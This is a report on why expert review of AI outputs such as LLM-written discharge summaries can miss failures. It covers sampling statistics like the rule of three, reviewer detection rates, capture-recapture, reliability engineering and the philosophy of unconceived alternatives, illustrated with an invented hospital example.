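# Why expert validation misses failures that have not happened yet, and how review of AI outputs can look for them

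## What expert validation is and the four ways it can miss a failure

Expert validation is a judgment by people with domain knowledge, such as doctors, lawyers, engineers or programmers, that a system or its outputs are fit for use. They make that judgment by reviewing the system's outputs, tests or design. The practice is older than AI, but large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, have created much more work for it, because they can write a plausible medical letter or contract that only someone in the field can check. An expert's approval is good evidence about the kinds of error the expert knows and has had a chance to see, but much weaker evidence about errors that are rare, that lie outside the expert's experience, or that will arise only after the review. The approval looks the same in either case, and the expert may feel equally sure.

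### What experts do for AI systems

The simplest form of expert validation is grading a model's answers. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, describes Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks chatbots questions from her own practice, sometimes in the words a patient would use and sometimes in medical jargon, and steps in when an answer looks misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Experts like her score the answers against a rubric, a list of criteria they write with colleagues in their field, and AI developers use the scores to train the model further. Mercor, the company that hires her, has more than 100,000 such freelancers in fields from medicine to winemaking, according to CBS News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*.

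Experts also help build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), uses tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote from their own jobs. Other professionals reviewed each task an average of five times, and a further group compared unlabeled work by humans and models. A comparison took over an hour. Even so, two experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

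Experts often write the scoring criteria too. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, reports that 262 physicians contributed to one medical benchmark and 182 legal and financial professionals to another. It also cites a finding that an LLM judge was about 27% more accurate with expert-written criteria than with model-written ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written criteria tend to be generic and under-specified.

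Experts may check a sample of a machine-built benchmark. For *LiveMedBench* (2026), two physicians reviewed 50 randomly chosen medical cases and 292 scoring criteria. One approved about 98% of the case descriptions and questions, and the other approved all of them. Approval rates this high are equally consistent with a very good dataset and with lenient reviewers. Distinguishing the two requires the reviewers' detection rate, which is the share of existing errors that they flag. Measuring that rate requires material with known errors.

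Some experts try to make the model fail. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business report on this work, Mercor's experts write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to draw a wrong answer, then correct the model's answer. This is close to red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail before others do, though the immediate product is training material. The last task is sign-off, where an expert states that a system may go into use.

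### Why anyone asks experts

The alternatives to expert validation are worse. Lay readers in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) could not tell AI answers from doctors' answers, and they rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'. In *But it sounded confident* (2026), Denecke and Gabarron had 115 members of the public judge chatbot advice. Most recognized a bad answer about heartburn, but 36% accepted a bad answer about a headache with disturbed vision. The second study is weaker evidence because Denecke and Gabarron decided which answers were bad themselves, and no clinician checked their labels.

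Automatic scores miss a different kind of failure. The traditional ones, BLEU and ROUGE, measure how much a text's wording overlaps with that of a reference text. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues note in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026) that these scores are often high for medical summaries that omit key findings. An LLM judge does better than word-counting, but its agreement with specialists varies. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), agreement differed between dietetics and mental health and between questions, and telling the model to act as an expert only sometimes helped. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) concludes that an LLM judge agrees more with people who know the general area than with deep experts, although on one measure, the relevance of an answer, it agreed more with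 the deep experts (54.7% against 43.3%).

A specialist can catch plausible errors that other checks would miss. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary of a simulated patient record gave worsening diabetes as the reason for a higher dose of medication. A clinician opened the full record and found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the starting dose well. The blood test that could have shown any worsening had not yet been done. A lay reader would have had no reason to doubt the summary's explanation, and the error would hardly have affected a word-overlap score.

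### A proposal to put experts in charge

Gren and Dobslaw (2026), in *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)*, propose that organisations building an LLM into work such as human resources (HR), finance or law put experts in charge of the system from the start. The framework has four stages. Experts first specify what the system should do and what limits it must keep to. An HR specialist might insist that certain interpretations of the rules always carry a disclaimer, however accurate they are. The experts then clean up and maintain the documents from which the system draws its answers. In the third stage, validation, the AI proposes test cases and the experts correct and extend the list. For patient intake forms, it might suggest patients with several insurers, or children whose parents have divorced. Gren and Dobslaw expect three to five rounds of validation before the system meets the experts'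 standards. After release, the same experts monitor it through spot checks, user feedback and periodic full reviews, and turn each fault they find into a new test. Technical staff cannot override the experts on domain correctness at any stage.

The plan depends heavily on foresight. Gren and Dobslaw count recognizing edge cases, the unusual situations at the margin of what a system has to handle, as part of domain expertise. They also hold that experts and an AI in dialogue explore possible failures more thoroughly than either could alone. They do not test that claim, and they describe their own trials as early.

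They concede that real use "consistently shows patterns not anticipated during testing". Their example is an HR system whose users ask how vacation rules interact with parental leave, a combination that the first tests might not cover. The monitoring stage is meant to handle such cases, and for an HR chatbot that may be good enough. Someone complains about a wrong answer, and a new test is added. This works less well where the first occurrence already does serious harm, or where the person harmed never learns that the output was wrong.

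### Failures that do not exist yet

A failure mode is a distinct way a system can go wrong, and an instance is a single occasion when it does. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* drew on comments from ten physicians about AI summaries of patients' charts. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when it was "moderate". That error is an instance, and correcting the word fixes only one chart. The failure mode is broader, perhaps that the system misreports grades of severity, and reviewers find it only if someone asks what else the same fault could affect, such as the stage of a tumour.

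How broadly to define a failure mode is partly a choice. Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, had clinicians sort content errors into missing, irrelevant and hallucinated (invented) information. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), researchers and scientists reviewed 68 answers to scholarly questions and named 20 error patterns in seven categories. Almost any future error would fit one of the three broad classes, so that list looks complete but gives a reviewer little to search for. A finer list names more specific errors to look for, and reviewers can notice sooner when something is missing from it.

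A rare failure also differs from a new one. A rare failure already happens at a low rate in the system under review, so a large enough sample will eventually contain it. But no sample of output from the day of the review, however large, can contain a failure that doesn't happen yet.

New failures can arise for several reasons, and one is a change to the model. At the University Medical Centre Groningen, Mehri and colleagues tested an AI tool that writes discharge summaries. The vendor of the hospital's record system chose and maintained the model, and the researchers could not configure or replace it. Gren and Dobslaw warn that providers' frequent updates can subtly change a system's behaviour.

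What users do with the output may also change. The summaries in the Groningen test were unedited, but in live use doctors receive them as drafts that they must review and correct. Doctors reviewing these drafts may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, and a test of unedited text cannot measure this.

A failure can also arise when the setting changes while the model and its users stay the same. *Help Wanted*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of an algorithm that has learned to identify enemy tanks from data about Russian tanks and does so very accurately. Then a member of the user's own coalition arrives with Russian tanks. The algorithm behaves exactly as before, but identifying these tanks as enemy is now an error. Reviewers could have tested this behaviour in advance, but to recognise it as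 an error, someone would have had to think of a coalition member using Russian tanks.

### Where a review loses a failure

Evidence on expert review comes from statistics, psychology, engineering and medicine, which have no common scheme for organizing it. This report sorts the evidence by the point at which a review misses a failure. A review can miss a failure because nobody thought of it (not imagined), because no reviewed case showed it (not sampled), because a reviewed case showed it but passed anyway (not noticed), or because somebody raised a warning and others overruled it (not acted on). These four categories are a working division, not an established taxonomy.

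An invented example illustrates all four ways. A hospital wants an AI system to write its discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what should happen next. Five physicians each read 100 summaries, all from one month of ordinary admissions, and approve all 500. The hospital starts using the system, and over the next year four patients come to harm.

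The first harm begins when the hospital buys software that turns bedside conversations into notes. The notes include a drug that a doctor mentioned but decided against, and the AI system lists it as prescribed. Nobody had imagined this failure. No such notes existed at the time of the review, so checking another 500 summaries or adding another five physicians would not have revealed it. The hospital needed a way to help people imagine failures outside their own experience or, failing that, a gradual release so that the first unexpected failure would reach few patients.

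Another patient takes a drug once a week, and the summary lists it as daily. Dosing errors were at the top of the physicians' list, but the system makes this one only when a dose changes during a transfer between wards. The error occurs in perhaps one in 2,000 discharges, so a sample of 500 ordinary cases can easily miss it, as this one did. Reviewing more cases helps here, but selecting them deliberately helps more. Someone could have searched the archive for patients on weekly drugs whose dose changed mid-stay and given those cases to the physicians.

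The third failure was in the summaries the physician reviewed, but nobody noticed it. One of the 500 summaries described a patient's kidney function as stable although the blood results showed it falling. The physician read a fluent, sensible paragraph and approved it without opening the record. A larger sample might have made the error even easier to miss by leaving less time for each case. Better access to the record, a second reader, or a checklist would have helped. When ten scientists tried the list of error patterns in *An Expert Schema*, it helped them detect problems they had previously overlooked.

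The Groningen study is close to a real version of this example, and it shows how hard it can be to interpret a clean result. Eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries, one by the AI tool and one by a physician, without knowing which was which. They were told to watch for hallucinations and reported none, but they didn't have the full patient record. They might have noticed a flat contradiction between the two summaries, but an invented detail that fit the story would have been hard to detect. Mehri and colleagues defend the arrangement as realistic, since a family doctor also reads the summary without the record. That is a fair reason to test usefulness this way, but the same arrangement is poorly suited to finding invented details.

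In Ghent, Deschepper and colleagues gave 31 clinicians summaries from the same model, GPT-4o, along with the source letters. These clinicians did mark hallucinations, most often in the medication section. The prompts and source texts differed between the two hospitals, so the contrast does not prove that the Groningen raters missed anything. It is still a reason to ask what reviewers could compare the output with whenever they report no errors.

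The last patient in the invented case missed a heart check. One physician had approved her hundred summaries but noted that several from cardiology left out the follow-up appointment. The project team read her remark, judged the omission minor and kept the launch date. Her review had caught the problem, and sharper reviewers would only have given the same team more remarks to set aside. The hospital lacked a rule about who may stop a release and what must happen after an objection. Gren and Dobslaw's ban on overriding experts is such a rule, but it binds only the technical staff, and someone else often decides the launch date.

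In practice, the four points affect one another. A failure that nobody imagined can still turn up in a sample by luck, and an alert reader may catch it. Imagining it beforehand lets reviewers build cases that provoke it and look for it as they read. Fixing one point can also fail to help if the review goes wrong at the next. The archive search for weekly drugs would find the right patients for the physicians to review, but they would still approve the wrong dose if they read the summaries without the records.

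## What a clean review proves about failures nobody has seen

In the invented hospital example, five physicians approved 500 discharge summaries and rejected none. From a result like that, a short calculation gives an upper limit on how often the system fails. The limit is higher than a perfect score suggests, and it rises further if reviewers overlook errors or people start using the system differently.

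### From 500 clean summaries to a failure rate

Assume for now that the physicians notice every failure in the summaries they read, and that the 500 are a random sample of everything the system will write. Let p be the share of summaries that contain a failure. One summary is clean with probability 1 − p, so 500 independent summaries are all clean with probability (1 − p)^500. At a failure rate of 2% that would almost never happen, while at 0.1% it would happen about 61% of the time. By convention, the upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

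(1 − p)^500 = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives 500 × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so 500p is about 3 and p is about 0.6%. The same steps give 3/n for any number n of clean cases, which statisticians call the rule of three.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use the rule of three when they reported series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They recommend it for samples above 30. For smaller samples, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 14% for 20 clean cases.

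The true failure rate may be far below 0.6%, or zero, but the review cannot rule out 0.6% at the usual level of confidence. For a vendor whose system writes 100,000 summaries a day across many hospitals, that rate would mean about 600 failures a day. People sometimes treat the bound as a cautious estimate of the rate, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this can backfire when the number is used in further calculations. In drug safety, regulatory guidance has companies use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that no trial patient had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

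The formula also gives the chance that a failure with known frequency p appears at least once among 500 outputs, which is 1 − (1 − p)^500.

| How often the failure occurs | Failures a day at 100,000 uses | Chance of at least one among 500 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 99% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 39% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 50 | 22% | about 6,000 |
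| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 5% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.5% | about 300,000 |

The hospital's error with weekly drugs, which occurred in one in 2,000 summaries, was therefore more likely than not to be missing from the sample. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs has only about a 5% chance of appearing in it. The physicians would have to read about 30,000 summaries to have a 95% chance of seeing such a failure, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each. That workload is one reason to search for failures automatically, or to try to forecast rare behaviour from the tail of a smaller sample.

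### Allowing for what reviewers miss

So far, a review that flagged no failures has been taken to mean that there were none. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool medical studies, tells them to ask how thorough the search for harm was before they draw any conclusion from a count of zero.

The formula can also account for failures that reviewers miss. If a share p of summaries contain a failure and reviewers flag a share d of the failures they see, the probability that a summary is flagged is p × d. The equation becomes (1 − pd)^500 = 0.05, and the upper bound on p becomes about 3/(500d). If we assume a detection rate of 50%, the bound doubles to 1.2%, or about 1,200 failures a day at 100,000 uses a day. At a detection rate of 10%, it is 6%. Researchers can measure d by planting known errors, but not from a clean review.

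In the Groningen study, the upper bound depends heavily on the clinicians' detection rate, d. If the 292 pairs of summaries count as independent cases and the clinicians would have caught every hallucination, the bound is about 1%. But the clinicians didn't have the full patient record, so their detection rate for plausible inventions may have been close to zero, and as d approaches zero the formula stops giving any bound.

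An average detection rate can hide a type of error that reviewers never catch. Suppose reviewers catch every wrong dose but never catch an invented reason for a change of dose. If the two errors are equally common, the average detection rate is 50%. A clean review then puts an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of wrong doses but no bound on the rate of invented reasons.

A second reader helps to the extent that the two readers miss different failures. If each catches 50% of failures and their misses are independent, together they catch 75%, and the bound falls from 1.2% to 0.8%. If they miss the same failures, the second reader adds nothing. Agreement between the readers does not show that their misses are independent, because, as *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) points out, judges who share a bias will also agree with each other.

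Engineers met the same difficulty with backup software. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), Butler and Finelli of NASA consider three versions of a life-critical program, written by separate teams from one specification, with a vote on every output. They assume that each version fails once in a million runs and that the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred.

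The summaries may also depend on one another. Zhao notes that 2,000 language model responses that share users, source documents or the state of the service can hold much less information than 2,000 independent ones. As an extreme case, suppose the hospital's 500 summaries came from 50 templates, ten from each, and summaries from the same template always succeed or fail together. The physicians would then have only 50 independent results, and the bound would be about 6%.

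### Estimating how much is still unseen

When a review does find failures, they give some information about the ones it did not find. Suppose that in their 500 summaries the physicians had logged several failure modes, eight of which appeared exactly once. Good-Turing estimation divides the number of modes seen once by the number of summaries to estimate the chance that the next summary shows a new failure mode. Here that chance is about 8/500, or 1.6%.

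To see why, suppose the 500 summaries are shuffled. The last one shows a failure mode absent from the other 499 only if it is one of the eight with a one-off failure (assuming no summary has two), so the chance is 8 in 500, or 0.016. The chance that the 501st summary shows a new failure mode is almost the same. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing like a biologist's search for new species, also uses the inverse of this figure. Here the inverse is about 63, the number of further summaries the physicians could expect to read before finding a new failure mode.

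A clean review has no one-off failures, so the formula would put the chance of a new one at zero, which is too optimistic. But the method can count every kind of behaviour, including harmless kinds. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the estimate is then an upper bound on the chance of an error, even when testing has found none. If 20 of the 500 clean summaries were each the only one of their kind, such as the only one about a transplant patient or the only one about a patient on a weekly drug, the estimated chance that the next summary would be of a new kind would be 4%. That limits the chance of a new failure only if the failure would come with a new kind of case, because a familiar kind of case can also go wrong in a new way.

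Capture-recapture estimates how many failure modes there are. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking a catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 failure modes and another, working separately, finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The first reviewer found 6 of the second reviewer's 10, or 60%. If she also found 60% of all the failure modes, the total is 12 / 0.6 = 20. The two lists together contain 16 different modes, so an estimated 4 remain unseen.

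The estimate is too low when both reviewers find the same failure modes easy to spot. Suppose there are 40 failure modes. Ten are familiar from medical training, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each of them. The other 30 are unfamiliar, and each reviewer has a 10% chance of finding each of those. On average, each reviewer finds 11 modes, and between 6 and 7 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 18, less than half the true number. The lists overlap this much, even though the reviewers never spoke to each other, because the same modes were easy for both. If their training gives them no chance of finding some modes, the estimate leaves those out entirely.

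*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same effect in programs that separate teams wrote for one task. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Reviewers with very different jobs can have the opposite effect on the estimate. A pharmacist who reads only the medication list and a cardiologist who reads only the heart findings will find few of the same errors, so the formula will give a total that is too high.

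A count of unseen failure modes is also a poor guide to how often they will cause trouble. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Four unseen modes could be of either kind. Capture-recapture doesn't measure how often a mode occurs or how much harm it does, which are what matter to a patient.

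Both methods also need reviewers to record which failure mode they saw in an output, not just whether it passed or failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a log which counts failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use it cautiously.

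### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

For some systems, a bound of 0.6%, or even 0.001%, is far too high. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that this is less extreme than it sounds, because it still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

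One model of failure-free running assumes that failures arrive at random at a constant rate and that the observer starts with no opinion about the software. After T hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is T/(T + t). A thousand clean hours therefore justify even odds of surviving the next thousand, and even odds of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure.

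By the same reasoning, the hospital's vendor can expect, with 50% probability, that the next 500 summaries will all be clean. The system writes 100,000 summaries a day, so it writes 500 in about seven minutes.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion with classical statistics. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testing one copy would take more than 1.1 million years on average to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years.

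Repairing each failure and testing again helps less and less, because frequent faults show up early and rare ones take longer and longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, the total running time after 40 failures was about 22 times the estimated average wait for the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was about 70. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only a long run without failures afterwards is direct evidence that it hasn't. Likewise, in Gren and Dobslaw's repeated rounds of validation, a change to the prompt after the third round weakens the evidence from the first three.

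The lowest failure rate that testing can establish depends on the testing budget. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) object to readers who credit them with a fixed numerical limit. They say cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether an output is a failure, now matter more. Language models are an extreme case because a vendor can generate 300,000 summaries quickly, but someone still has to judge them.

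### What evidence about the design can add

Testing is not the only source of confidence in a system. Engineers also know how it was built, how simple it is, and how similar designs have fared. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, show how such evidence could support claims that testing alone cannot. Let F be the probability that the software contains no relevant fault at all, and q the chance that it fails on a single use if it does contain one. The probability that it survives n uses is

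F + (1 − F)(1 − q)^n

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. If inspection of the design justifies 99% confidence that the software is fault-free, the chance of surviving any number of uses is at least 99%. Test flights give some protection in case the software is faulty. A thousand flights are weak evidence about the hundred million or more that an aircraft type may make in its lifetime, but they can support a forecast for a small fleet over six months, and the flights in those six months then support the next forecast. Rushby and colleagues argue that this explains how certification works in commercial aviation. They present it as a theory that still needs experiments, including a check on what values of F assessors could defend.

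The weak point is F, because the conclusion is only as well founded as the belief that goes into it. Littlewood and Strigini gave an example in 1993. An engineer tests a program for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours. To reach that conclusion, she must have put the chance at 46% before the test began.

Suppose two colleagues disagree about whether a system that writes summaries has a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs. One puts the probability at 50% and the other at 10%. Reviewers then check 500 summaries and find no instance of it. The chance of that result is about 95% if the failure exists and 100% if it doesn't, so by Bayes' rule, the first colleague's estimate should fall to about 49% and the second's to 9.6%. They still disagree almost as much as before. If the failure in question occurred once in 100 outputs, the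 same result would bring both estimates below 1%.

A high value of F is also hard to defend for a machine-learning system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) contrasts simple protection software, which may be fault-free, with autonomous-vehicle software, which cannot be expected to be fault-free because it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. The same seems true of a language model that writes medical letters. If so, F is close to zero and the formula loses most of its benefit.

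Assessors can still use weaker beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only part of a belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The method then takes the most pessimistic answer that any complete set of beliefs consistent with this statement would give, so details she has no evidence for can't make the result more optimistic. She still has to justify the 80%, and for a new kind of system she has to allow for the catch-all, the possibilities nobody has listed.

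### When use no longer resembles the review

All of these formulas assume that future cases will be of the same kinds as the reviewed ones, in the same proportions, and that the same system will produce the output. Reliability engineers call the mix of tasks and conditions in real use the operational profile. Two users of the same model can have different profiles and therefore see different failure rates. Zhao reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions were like those in the first test and 10% like those in the second, about 87% of the answers would be right. With the proportions reversed, about 59% would be right.

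The bound from a clean review may no longer hold if the mix of patients changes. Suppose that 25 of the hospital's 500 summaries, or 5%, were for patients who had moved between wards, and all 25 were clean. The exact formula for 25 clean cases allows a failure rate of up to 11% among such patients. While they make up 5% of discharges, this adds less than 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate. If the hospital then becomes a regional referral centre and they make up 40% of discharges, the overall failure rate could be about 4.5%, even if every other summary is perfect. That is more than seven times the original bound, although neither the model nor the review has changed. At 100,000 uses a day, it would mean about 4,500 failures. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) provides a way to calculate a bound when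 the tests and the actual use have different mixes.

Reviewers sometimes create the mismatch on purpose by picking difficult cases. This is a good way to find failures, but the share of failures among these cases differs from the share in ordinary use. Zhao explains that assessors can correct for this by weighting each result by how common that kind of case is in ordinary use. They need to know the real frequencies to do so.

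Whether a new case resembles the reviewed ones also depends on its wording and layout. In one test that Zhao cites, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, another older model, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A hospital that changes the template of its admission notes gives the model new input, even if its staff consider the cases unchanged.

Evidence gathered before a change can still count after it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an autonomous vehicle that has driven safely through the winter in one city and will now drive there in summer. The assessor in the example is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident for each season that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 scenarios. On these assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count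 as much as about 120 clean summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence, because the assessor still doubts whether the seasons are comparable. The ratio is specific to this example, and the calculation assumes that only the conditions change and the vehicle stays the same, so it would not cover a vendor's update to the model behind the hospital's summaries.

The hospital's first failure, with the notes from recorded conversations, is even harder to rule out. The physicians reviewed no summaries based on such notes, so the upper bound on the failure rate for those summaries is 100%. If the notes feed into 10% of summaries, the physicians' 500 approvals cannot rule out an overall failure rate of just over 10%. The hospital can calculate that figure only if someone there knows that the notes are coming and suspects that the system might handle them differently.

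## Reasoning about possibilities nobody has thought of

Philosophers of science have long worried about possibilities that nobody has thought of. Even if a theory has beaten every known rival, there may be rivals that scientists have not thought of. Decision theorists ask how a reasonable person should spread her confidence when she suspects that her list of possibilities is incomplete.

### The problem of unconceived alternatives

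Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its competitors, a method that philosophers call eliminative inference. It works only if the true theory is among those considered. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, traces this concern to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked whether two hypotheses in physics ever cover every possibility, as two contradictory statements in geometry do. In Duhem's example, an experiment that rules out light being made of particles does not prove that light is a wave, because it might be something else.

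The mere possibility of another theory is little reason to doubt a good one. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the American philosopher of science Kyle Stanford tries to give a stronger reason. Eliminative inference, which supports a theory by ruling out its rivals, is reliable only where scientists have probably thought of all the serious alternatives. Stanford argues from history that in fundamental science they usually had not. Theorists repeatedly missed rivals that the evidence of their day supported about as well as their own theory, and that later scientists accepted. Because today's scientists are similar thinkers working on similar questions, he concludes that they have probably missed serious rivals too, and that a theory's survival against the known ones is weak evidence that it is true.

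The *Review of the book Exceeding Our Grasp* points out that Stanford's cases come mainly from biology, whereas most of the earlier debate concerned physics. Darwin proposed that cells all over a parent's body shed tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass the parent's traits to the child. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered a simpler explanation, that parent and child resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. This explanation fitted the facts Darwin already had, so he did not need new evidence to consider it.

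The pessimistic induction is an older argument that current theories will probably turn out to be false, because many successful earlier ones did. Stanford looks instead at how often capable theorists thought of all the explanations their evidence allowed, which makes his argument easier to apply to reviewers.

Some philosophers accept that past theories were replaced by rivals nobody had yet conceived of, but deny that this gives us much reason to doubt current theories. They say that a discarded theory often had a sound part, such as a set of equations, that accounted for what the theory explained and survived in its successor. An unconceived rival to a current theory would probably keep the sound parts too. But those parts are hard to identify in advance, and in hindsight it is easy to credit whatever survived with the old theory's success.

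Others reply that scientists now search more thoroughly. Each field has far more researchers than in Darwin's day, with better instruments, and they can make their names by proposing a rival theory. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for large grants now favour work that extends accepted theory. Having more researchers does not necessarily make the search more thorough, because a thousand people with the same training may all look in the same places, as the two reviewers did in the capture-recapture example.

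The argument's strength also varies by field. It is strongest for theories about things that are hard to observe, such as the mechanism of heredity in Darwin's time, and weak when a mechanic is working out which of a car's four tyres is leaking.

### From theories to failure modes

The problem is in one respect worse for failure modes than for theories. A rival theory has to explain roughly everything the accepted theory explains, so serious rivals are hard to find. An unlisted failure mode only has to be compatible with the tests the system has passed. A system can have several such failure modes, and one serious one is enough to make it unsafe.

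A coarse list, such as the three classes of content error that the Ghent clinicians used, avoids the gaps. But reviewers could not eliminate any class on it, because no set of tests can rule out a whole class such as missing information.

In other respects reviewers are better off than theorists. They can tolerate missing a failure mode that is rare and harmless, whereas a philosopher who claims that a theory is true is wrong if it is false. Finding a failure mode also seldom takes a conceptual breakthrough. Any physician would have understood the problem with recorded conversations if a colleague had mentioned it. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) uses the term "limited awareness" both for possibilities that people could not yet have conceived of and for ones they overlooked. Early industrialists could not have allowed for a global greenhouse effect, which was beyond the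 science of their time, while someone choosing a career may forget to consider her health. A prompt or a conversation can fix forgetfulness but would not have helped the industrialists.

The historical step in Stanford's argument applies least well to AI review. Stanford draws on several generations of theorists in one field, but reviewers of a new kind of AI system have no comparable record. Experience from another industry is relevant only if people there overlook failures for similar reasons.

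### What a clean test does to "something else"

In Bayesian reasoning, a person gives each hypothesis a starting probability, called the prior. When evidence arrives, she multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. The philosopher Abner Shimony therefore suggested in 1970 that scientists add a catch-all hypothesis, which is true if all the listed ones are false.

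Suppose a system passes its reviewers' tests. Before testing, the reviewers thought it was safe with probability 0.80, had a particular known failure with probability 0.15, and had some other serious failure with probability 0.05. A safe system always passes the tests, and a system with the known failure passes 5% of the time. The reviewers assume that a system with some other serious failure passes 90% of the time.

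| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of passing | Prior × chance | Probability after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.80 | 1 | 0.8000 | 93.8% |
| Known failure | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0075 | 0.9% |
| Something else | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.0450 | 5.3% |

The reviewers are right to be more confident that the system is safe. The known failure is now very unlikely, but the probability of "something else" has risen slightly. Before the tests, the known failure was three times as likely as "something else", and now it is one-sixth as likely. If the system passed the same tests again, the probability of the known failure would fall to about 0.04%, while "something else" would stay at around 5%, assuming that a failure of this kind that got past the tests once would get past them again.

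The reviewers can measure the 5% for the known failure by building systems with that fault and counting how many pass. They have no such method for the 90%. The likelihood of the catch-all is an average over everything it contains:

P(pass | something else) = w₁ × P(pass | H₁) + w₂ × P(pass | H₂) + …

Here H₁, H₂ and so on are the unlisted failures, and each weight w is the corresponding failure's share of the catch-all's probability. To work out the sum, the reviewers would need a list of the unlisted failures, and with that list they would have little need for a catch-all. De Canson (2024) recounts in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that the philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote of the catch-all's "utter intractability" for this reason.

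The result depends on the assumed chance that an unlisted failure passes the test. If that chance were 5%, as for the known failure, the probability of "something else" would drop to 0.3%. At 50% it would drop to 3%, and at 100% it would rise to 5.8%. A clean test raises the probability of an unlisted failure if the assumed chance is above 85%, the average chance of passing for the two listed hypotheses.

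The prior of 0.05 is no easier to justify. Fault trees usually have a branch for all other causes, and experimenters have asked people to estimate its probability, but having an estimate doesn't justify it. Good-Turing estimation gives some basis for a number, but only while conditions stay the same.

But de Canson argues that people can know useful things about a catch-all without knowing what is in it. Someone with a wrapped book might be able to think only of novels and poetry collections. If the friend who gave it to her loves experimental literature, she has good reason to expect something else. A physicist who knows how many past theories failed can likewise think it highly probable that the true theory is one nobody has formulated. On this view, Stanford's history is evidence about how probable the catch-all is.

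The same reasoning gives some support to a high figure in the example, though not to 90% in particular. If the reviewers designed their tests around the known failure, they aimed none of them at a failure they hadn't thought of, so such a failure would probably get through. The support would be weaker if the tests included a large random sample of ordinary cases.

### Making room for a new possibility

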